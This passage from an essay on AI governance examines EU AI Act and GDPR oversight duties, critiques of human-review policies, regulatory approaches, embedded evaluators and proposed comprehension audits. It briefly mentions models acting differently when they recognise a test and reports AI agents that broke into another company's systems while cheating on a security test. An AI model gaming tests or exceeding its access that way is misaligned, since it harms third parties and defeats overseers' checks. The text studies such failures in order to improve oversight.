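A more serious weakness of planted errors is that they are only as subtle as people can make them. Anthropic acknowledges that artificial behaviours may not resemble those that arise by accident. A checker might do well on every flaw that engineers think of but miss one that only a more capable model would think of. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The gap between checkers and the models they check could also widen over time. Elasky and colleagues cite research in which larger models became better critics but also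 produced work that was harder to criticise. They also cite research in which every oversight method tested worked less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

Errors from real use can make the tests less artificial. If a hospital discovers that its triage tool has been underestimating how urgently older women need care, it can run its checker on the records from before the discovery and see whether the checker would have flagged the problem.

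## What the law requires operators to understand

European Union law sets a much lower standard than Christiano's strict requirement. Four articles of the AI Act concern what people who run or oversee AI systems should understand. None requires these people to know how a model works inside. Only Article 4 applies so far.

| Article | Who owes the duty | Understanding it should produce | Applies from |
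|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (AI literacy) | Developers and operators of any AI system | General knowledge of AI, suited to the person's job | February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| 13 (information) | Developers of high-risk systems | Behavioural understanding, including how to read the output | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 (human oversight) | Developers of high-risk systems | Behavioural understanding and boundary awareness | December 2027 or August 2028 |
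| 26 (operators' duties) | Operators of high-risk systems | Whatever competence the oversight needs, which usually includes task understanding | December 2027 or August 2028 |

### What developers owe to overseers

Article 13 (reproduced in RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*) requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for operators to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply clear and complete instructions that cover the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. A hospital could therefore expect a warning if the developer of its triage tool knew that the tool underrated older women, but the developer could only report this weakness if it had looked for it.

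Article 14 concerns the people who watch the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as it has stood since July 2026, the developer must deliver the system in such a way that overseers can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
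- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes to a safe halt

The Commission's original proposal was more demanding. It said that overseers should "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021). Nobody could do that for a large model, because even its developers keep discovering new abilities and weaknesses after release. The final version replaces "fully" with "properly" and adds "relevant", so an overseer needs to know only what matters for the job. This makes the duty possible to meet, but the Act doesn't define either word.

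Capacities and limitations are facts about what a system does, and a developer can establish them by testing. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help an overseer read the output. A developer that can't explain its model could therefore still comply if it tested the model well and described the results clearly. The Act comes closest to requiring mechanistic understanding in its rules on technical documentation, where the developer has to describe the system's general logic and main design choices. That documentation is written for the authorities rather than for people who use the system, such as nurses or loan officers.

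Article 14 covers two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, knowledge and causal power, and does little about the other two. It also requires only that the developer make understanding possible. A developer that displays a warning about automation bias may well have done its duty even if the overseer ignores it. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the law should require awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the bias itself. Their doubt seems justified. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment put their employers' interests ahead of fairness, and a warning about automation bias would not have changed that.

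### Whether operators have to oversee at all

Article 26 requires operators to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Competence" is the only word in the four articles that is clearly broad enough to include knowledge of the work itself, which was the best protection against wrong suggestions in the mammogram study. The Act doesn't require an exam or a minimum amount of experience. Its preamble expands on competence by singling out an adequate level of AI literacy.

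*Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the Polish legal publication In Principle, finds a more basic problem. Read literally, Article 26 specifies who should oversee a system if the operator decides to have it overseen, but doesn't require the operator to have it overseen. Article 14 requires developers to build systems that people can oversee, but not systems that stop working when nobody oversees them. Another paragraph of Article 26 preserves the operator's freedom to organise its own resources. An operator might conclude from these provisions that oversight is optional.

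*In Principle* rejects this reading, for good reasons. Operators must follow the developer's instructions, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures, so an operator who ignores the measures breaks the instructions. The preamble describes oversight as necessary for reducing risk. Some operators must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights and describe how they carry out oversight, which would make little sense if oversight were optional. The main duty is still weak in one respect, because it depends on what the developer writes, and if the instructions contain little about oversight, the operator has little to follow.

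The Act also leaves open how closely people have to be involved. It expressly requires a human check of each result only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for policing and border control. For other systems, *In Principle* describes looser arrangements, including one in which people control only the system's overall operation. In its example, an employer uses AI to decide pay rises, and the overseer checks that the results as a whole meet some standard of equality, without reviewing individual rises. That could reveal a bias across many employees, but it would not help an employee whose rise was wrong for a reason specific to her case.

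### What changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Its main change to the rules on understanding is in Article 4.

Article 4 used to require developers and operators to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but the new text says they needn't guarantee any particular level in any individual. The legislators explained that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms. An employer whose staff learned nothing from a course could have been in difficulty under the old text, but can now cite the course as a measure it took.

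This probably matters less for oversight than it seems to. The old duty already required only best efforts, and the experiments described earlier give little reason to think that general knowledge of AI makes people better at catching its errors. The Omnibus also didn't reword Article 26, which contains the duty to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary competence and training.

The Omnibus did postpone that duty, along with Articles 13 and 14. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission can also limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to AI in products where product law already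 gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

If a developer sells a system before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules also apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. The same goes for later copies of the same model. A bank that installs a loan model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could keep using it for years without Article 14 applying. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

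More detailed guidance should eventually explain what "properly understand" means in practice. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, as it already had to for Articles 13 and 14. European standards bodies are also working on the subject, and ADVISORI's *Article 14 AI Act*, a consultancy's guide, expects the standard EN 18229-1 to give companies structured guidance on human oversight. Once the EU has formally recognised such a standard, authorities presume that a developer who follows it complies with the law. The committee that writes the standard may therefore have more influence than the legislators over how much overseers need to know. It could, for example, call for tests with planted errors, or only for a section in the manual.

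### When a human decision counts as automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where a law authorises the decision or the person explicitly consents. When a decision falls under Article 22, the person can generally demand human intervention and contest the decision, and is entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

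Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but an organisation can't escape it by paying someone to click "approve". European data protection authorities said in guidelines from 2018 that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Whether the law treats a decision as solely automated therefore depends partly on what the reviewer understands.

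The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for the applicant. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency explained the method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

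The court reasoned in part that if only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender generally wouldn't know how the score was produced. SCHUFA did know, but would have had no duty to explain. The ruling puts that duty on the organisation that knows how the score was produced. It doesn't set a measure for "strongly", so national courts must look at how much independent judgement the lender's staff actually use.

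The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already ruled similarly in April 2023. Uber had shut drivers out of its app after its software flagged them for possible fraud, and it said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this, but the appeal court found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. The drivers therefore had rights under Article 22.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, warn that most uses of AI will escape these protections because a human takes some part in them. They overstate this slightly, since people can ask for a copy of their personal data however an organisation made its decision. But they are right that the law gives organisations a reason to say that a human is involved without saying what the human does. They see the same incentive in the EU's now-withdrawn proposal for an AI liability directive, which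 didn't cover some systems in which a human played a role. Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap by entitling people to an explanation of the part that a high-risk system played in a decision, even if a human made it.

### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that they share two flaws. First, people can't do what the policies assume they can. They follow bad advice, override good advice and don't reliably notice bias. The second flaw follows from the first. Officials who believe a human will catch the mistakes can approve an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, and they can blame the human when it harms someone. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green concludes that these policies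 "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

Later research supports the first part of the argument, with some qualifications. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Michelle Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were on decision-making tasks. Combining the two helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. Adding a human reviewer could therefore improve a more accurate system less, or even make its results worse. But a combination that does worse than the AI alone can still do better than the person alone. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a reviewer would stop the occasional disastrous decision, which is a large part of what Article 14 is for.

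The second part of the argument is harder to test, because it depends on what officials would have done without the rule. If a city would have bought a flawed benefits system anyway, even a poor overseer might help a few people. But if officials approved the system because they were promised an overseer, the rule has done harm. Green gives good reasons to expect the second case, but nobody seems to have measured how common it is.

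Johann Laux, a legal scholar who also contributed to the framework by Gaube and colleagues, argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and that the AI Act gives little guidance on making them effective. He proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, as democracies do with officials. Organisations might require overseers to justify their decisions, limit how long they serve, have several people decide together, and let others review the result.

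Green also wants the duty to fall on institutions, so this is less of a reply to him than it first appears. Under his proposal, before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that it is suitable for the decision, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and then let the public review the case. The main difference is that Laux would improve oversight by expecting it to fail, while Green would make agencies prove that it works before relying on it.

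Article 26 makes the operator responsible for the overseer's training, authority and support, but it doesn't require the operator to show that its overseers catch errors. Adding that requirement would answer much of Green's objection, and methods for testing whether overseers catch errors already exist. The requirement would also expose cases in which no available person can catch them. Better institutions wouldn't solve that problem, so the operator would have to restrict the system or do without it.

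### Ninety seconds per file

Suppose a city's benefits office buys a tool that reads applications for housing support and recommends whether to grant each one. The AI Act treats this use as high-risk. A caseworker makes every final decision, but her targets allow ninety seconds per file, which comes to 280 files in a seven-hour day.

Training can meet some of Article 14's requirements before she opens a file. She can learn that the tool does badly with self-employed people whose income varies, what a score of 82 means, and that people tend to go along with a machine. In ninety seconds she can probably see that an applicant is self-employed, but she can't add up a year of invoices to find out whether the tool has misjudged that applicant. She could have the boundary awareness that Article 14 calls for and still be able to act on it only by setting the file aside for someone with more time.

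She can also override the tool, at least on paper. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes one click, but overriding it requires a written justification that takes ten minutes. Each override then uses time she could have spent on almost seven other files. The developer has given her the power that Article 14 requires, but the office's targets discourage her from using it.

The developer may have complied with the Act if its instructions described the tool's weaknesses and said how long a proper review takes. If they didn't mention time, its position is weaker, because oversight measures have to suit the context of use and any supplier to a benefits office should expect heavy caseloads. The office has a bigger problem, because it is hard to see how a caseworker has "the necessary support" if she doesn't have time to read the evidence. The Act doesn't specify a number of minutes, but Gaube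 and colleagues count available time among the organisational conditions for oversight. The Act puts these duties on the developer and the office, not on the caseworker.

The office can't rely on the later dates either. If it bought the tool before December 2027, it may have until August 2030 to comply with the high-risk rules, but the GDPR already applies. If she followed the tool in 279 of 280 files, an applicant could argue that the decisions were effectively automated. A careful reviewer would agree with a very accurate tool just as often, so the office would need better evidence in its defence, such as how many planted errors she catches at her normal speed.

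The office could also grant applications automatically when the tool recommends it, and have her review only the recommended refusals. If a proper review takes fifteen minutes, she can do 28 a day, which is exactly enough if the tool recommends refusing one application in ten. The office would need extra staff to check a sample of the grants, since the tool might approve people who don't qualify. It would also need a legal basis under Article 22, such as a law that authorises automatic grants. The present arrangement arguably needs a legal basis too, for both refusals and grants.

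## What regulators must understand themselves

An inspector who visits the benefits office can time the caseworker, read the supplier's manual and ask how many planted errors she catches, all without knowing much about machine learning. Inspecting the company that built the tool is harder. The company has the training data, the test results and the engineers, while the inspector sees mostly what the company hands over and may not know what else to ask for. The FAA's certification engineers were in this position when they evaluated an outdated version of MCAS.

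Regulators nearly always know less than the firms they regulate. A food inspector knows less about a soup factory than its manager does, and people still eat tinned soup safely. How much a regulator has to know depends partly on the kind of rule it enforces.

### Three kinds of rule

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer compare three approaches. A *technology-based*, or prescriptive, rule fixes the methods a firm must use. A *performance-based* rule sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. A *management-based* rule requires the firm to study its own risks and plan how to control them, usually with records that an inspector can read.

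A technology-based rule for soup might require the factory to heat every tin to 121°C for three minutes. This works because microbiologists know what kills the spores that cause botulism, and that doesn't change from year to year. A performance-based rule might allow one dangerous tin in a million. By the rule of three, checking that would mean opening about three million tins and finding none dangerous, and the factory couldn't sell any tin it opened. Under a management-based rule, the factory would identify each point where the soup could become contaminated and show how it controls the risk there.

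The same approaches applied to a triage tool would require quite different knowledge.

| Kind of rule | A possible rule for a triage tool | What the regulator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Use only these ten kinds of data, and retrain every six months | Which designs are safe, for every tool on the market |
| Performance-based | Miss no more than 1 in 100 patients who turn out to need intensive care | Which results matter, and how to measure them |
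| Management-based | Find out which patients the tool misjudges, and plan for them | How to tell a serious plan from a token one |

In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues that regulators will almost certainly never have the capacity to tell firms exactly how to design, train and use their algorithms. Performance standards are the obvious alternative, and they work fairly well for a triage tool but badly for a general-purpose model, because no regulator could set and monitor a standard for each of its uses. That leaves management-based rules, which Coglianese favours.

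*Leashes Not Guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares such rules to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore but protects other people only while someone holds it firmly. A regulator who can't tell a good safety plan from a bad one isn't holding the leash, whatever the law says. Spotting a bad plan may not take deep technical knowledge. An inspector could ask which failures the firm found last year and what it changed as a result, and a firm that found none probably wasn't looking for them. But a firm with a long list of minor failures might still have missed the serious one, and the inspector needs to know what serious failures look like to suspect that.

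US bank supervisors have worked in roughly this way for years. In their 2011 guidance on *model risk*, the risk of loss from relying on a faulty model, they expected banks to have their models challenged by people with the competence to find faults, a reason to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed. This is close to what Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that the 2026 revision excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance was written for models such as those used in conventional loan scoring. It does not cover an agent that collects an applicant's documents and drafts the decision, although other banking law still applies. The supervisors were probably right not to claim they knew how to validate an agent,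 but banks now lack this guidance for the systems they understand least.

### Hiring, compelling and licensing experts

A regulator that lacks knowledge can try to get it from someone else. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents from a developer, require access to a model, including its source code, and test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a risk its officials have missed. Without that help, the officials might not know which documents to demand.

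Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, hires researchers to test models directly, often before release. It has its own expertise, but it relies on agreements with developers for access to their models and can't require it.

In California, legislators have proposed making more use of private experts. Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, who would get some protection in injury lawsuits in return. The attorney general would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a weak certification scheme. Assembly Bill 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. Running a register takes far less technical knowledge, but it guarantees little about the quality of an audit. Illinois has already passed its Artificial Intelligence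 Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315), which Bodkin and colleagues include among the rules leading AI companies to adopt more formal procedures.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they are working against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses internally before release, or from weak procedures around a model that behaves well in tests. Apollo is paid for this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound.

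The investigation of the incident showed how hard it is to gain understanding after the fact. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs often left out key details or were overconfident. The people under investigation had had the same trouble with AI assistance.

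In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei called for *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged that his company would do the same. But as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, people familiar with the talks over the terms told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

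Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under an arrangement announced on 15 October, it gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company hardware, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessors, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

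Other evaluators get less, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also pays one evaluator, Accenture, with which it runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such ties.

An earlier and separate METR project at Anthropic shows what an outsider with good access can learn. From August to October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff had guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those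 guesses as very weak evidence. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator who only repeated what staff said would have been little use on either question.

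But readers can't check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

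Concern about competitors is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator. Bank supervisors routinely read confidential files that a bank's competitors never see. If the law gave officials the unredacted report and bound them to secrecy, competitors would learn nothing from it. The officials would still need to understand the report, and METR found that even its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret some of the evidence.

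OpenAI announced its programme with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help monitor training. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like consultancy than outside assessment.

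Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another AI safety group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. She thinks conversations with employees matter because they show an evaluator what it is missing. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

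Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of the pledge. He quotes one of Apollo's terms that seems particularly restrictive. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A regulator could use these reported refusals to decide what to ask the company for next.

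### Who judges the auditor?

A government that can't judge a model may be no better at judging the auditors it hires to do so. If so, it will struggle to tell whether their findings are right.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who also co-wrote the paper on comprehension audits, and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, offer a way round this in *Regulatory Markets*. Governments would license private regulators, and AI developers would have to hire one. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and the private regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them. A regulator whose clients didn't achieve the results could lose its licence. Officials would then need to know whether accidents had become rarer, but not how the private regulator had achieved this.

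This is a good answer where harm is frequent and visible. If two private regulators each supervised fleets of self-driving cars, officials could compare the crash rates after a year or so. It helps much less with rare disasters, since a strict regulator and a lax one could both go a decade without one. Performance-based rules have the same weakness, and this approach is essentially a performance-based rule for regulators. Developers might also choose whichever regulator scrutinized them least. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings turned out to be nearly worthless.

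A government can reduce that danger by assigning the auditors itself. Bodkin and colleagues consider compulsory audits a strong protection against conflicts of interest when the developer can't choose the auditor.

A regulator can also repeat some of the auditors' work. After the energy company Enron collapsed with accounts that its auditor had approved, the US Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect accounting firms. Its inspectors review a selection of audits for what the accountants missed. They must be able to do an audit themselves, but one team can check many firms, so the government needs far fewer experts than the industry employs. An AI regulator could similarly give two auditors the same model without telling either about the other, or plant a flaw and see who finds it.

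All these checks require a few people on the government's side who know the subject as well as the auditors do. Coglianese, who generally wants firms to do most of the work, similarly holds in *Regulating Machine Learning* (2023) that agencies must build up their own capacity in data science.

### Examining the people who run reactors

A regulator can also require the people it regulates to prove that they understand what they are doing. Nuclear power is a clear example. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from a reactor. A control panel light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. US regulators then considerably tightened their requirements for operator training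 and simulators.

Anyone who operates the controls of a US power reactor needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Candidates must score at least 80% on a written examination on subjects that include reactor physics, the design of their own plant and its emergency procedures. They also take a practical test, partly in a simulator, where examiners watch them deal with failures. The licence lasts six years, during which holders must pass a practical test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

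The plant's owner may write the examination, since its staff know the plant best. The Commission must approve the questions, and its own examiners conduct the practical test for a new licence. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know each plant as well as the owner does, but its examiners need to know enough to notice when a question is too easy or the examination leaves out an emergency it should cover.

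The examination covers mechanistic understanding, behavioural understanding and, in the simulator, boundary awareness. Physicists know how reactors work, so the examiners have right answers to mark against. Bodkin and colleagues mention similar schemes for medicines and company accounts, and observe that these certify people's understanding of systems whose principles are well understood. An examiner who asked an AI engineer why a large model produces one output rather than another would often have no right answer to mark against.

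### Do AI developers understand their own work?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of research that models do. Accounts like his are a few people's impressions, so Bodkin and colleagues looked for a broader measure.

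One study of public software projects by 224 organisations that develop AI compared early 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. Programmers on such projects submit each change for review, and other people can comment on particular lines. The median amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by 183%. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes with traceable AI use, and 46% as many on other changes.

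People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use, the same share as before. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with AI use, but that gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors. For accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, the review rate fell from around half to below 30%.

Reviewers seem to be working as hard as before but can't keep up. If contributors submit 2.8 times as much code and reviewers write 36% to 46% as many comments per line, the total number of comments has stayed about the same or risen slightly. This calculation is rough because the figures for code and comments come from different groups of people. The drop in comments per line also has less worrying possible explanations. AI may write longer code with fewer mistakes per line, or automatic reviewers may catch problems first. Public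 projects may also differ from the private work of leading developers.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly through *comprehension audits*. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or software, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it, much as examiners question a student about a thesis. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result would have to answer for all of it, even if AI did nearly everything.

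The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice that might last up to ninety minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions. Someone in the room must be able to explain each important aspect, but no single person has to know everything. The required depth depends on the subject.

| Required depth | Subjects |
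|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour |

If a team fails, the company has to stop developing the work and pause any release that depends on it, including internal releases, until the team shows that it understands. After repeated failures, the responsible department loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. A team that fails in a less important area gets a conditional pass with a deadline.

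Two invented cases, which an AI model drafted and the researchers edited, illustrate how much understanding is enough. In one, a team has built software that tries out many ways of training a model and automatically passes the version with the best combined score to other teams. The team leader explains the design well, but when an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, he says the software excludes it. A colleague checks the code and finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs. It could therefore have passed on a version that never took its safety test, and nobody in the room knows whether it has. The team fails, although colleagues had reviewed every change and all the usual indicators looked healthy.

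In the other case, an engineer got a strange test result, ran the test again and reported the second result. He can list three possible causes but admits that he doesn't know which is right, or how to justify dismissing the first run. He passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because he knows what he did and what he failed to establish. The researchers want to test for ignorance separately from poor judgement, partly so that people have no reason to hide mistakes. This is sensible for an audit, but it means that someone can pass without having done good science.

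### Why the audits exempt a model's internals

The lowest tier requires only as much knowledge of a model's internals as is normal in the industry, which is little. Every team that trains a large model would fail a stricter standard, so the standard would effectively ban the work. Auditors also could not use it to tell which teams had lost track of what they were doing.

Regulators can also find many faults without it. The fault in the scoring software was a failure of what Creel calls structural transparency. It had nothing to do with any model's weights, and a person could have found it by reading the code. Such faults become more likely as people stop reading code.

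The exemption has a drawback, though, because a team could explain its data, code and every decision perfectly and still have trained a model that cheats whenever it can. Comprehension audits don't cover that problem, which is left to tests of the model itself. Bodkin and colleagues describe the audits as an early warning and a brake, and don't claim that they make automated research safe.

### How many audits are enough?

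Auditors can't question every team about everything, so they have to sample. If a fraction $f$ of all contributions would fail, and auditors pick $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

Suppose a quarter of contributions would fail. The chance that auditors find no failures in 17 audits is $0.75^{17}$, or about 0.8%, so they have just over a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits give them only a 58% chance, and they would need 90 audits to reach 99%.

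| Contributions that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance | Chance with 17 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 99% |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 83% |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 58% |

A few audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but they can't show that nearly everyone understands their work. Even if a company passed all 17 audits, up to about 16% of its contributions might still be failures, at the usual 95% confidence level.

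The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they see. If they noticed only half, then in a company where a quarter of contributions should fail, only an eighth would appear to, and the auditors would need 35 audits instead of 17. The formula also works less well if failures are concentrated in one department. Auditors can deal with this by sampling each department separately and adding audits of work that looks suspicious, such as a large change that nobody commented on.

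### Cost, rehearsal and an untested test

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time spent giving auditors access and showing them round. At that rate, 90 audits would take over 4,000 hours and keep two auditors busy for most of a year. That is a trivial expense for companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations. Delay would hurt a developer more, since one failed audit could hold up a release while competitors carry on. Suitable auditors are also scarce, because they have to understand the work about as well as the people they question.

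Teams might rehearse by studying their code the night before an audit, or by memorising explanations that an AI wrote for them. Short notice makes this harder, and so do follow-up questions, like the one about runs that stop early. Auditors would also look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it. Some cramming would still be welcome, because the audit is meant to encourage engineers to read their own code properly, even if doing so just beforehand spoils the measurement. But a company might prepare only the few teams it expects auditors to choose, which is a good reason to choose some at random.

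Individual engineers could also be blamed for a pace of work that their managers set. Bodkin and colleagues would forbid retaliation, keep the results out of performance reviews and make an executive responsible for fixing failures. Whether staff trusted these protections would probably depend on what happened to the first team that failed.

No developer has yet tried a comprehension audit. If a pilot found hardly any gaps, that could mean that the staff understood their work or that the auditors asked poor questions, and the researchers admit that their pilot couldn't show which. To find out, an organiser could plant failures here too, by having a few volunteers defend a project they had only read about the day before. The auditors should be able to tell them from the people who built it.
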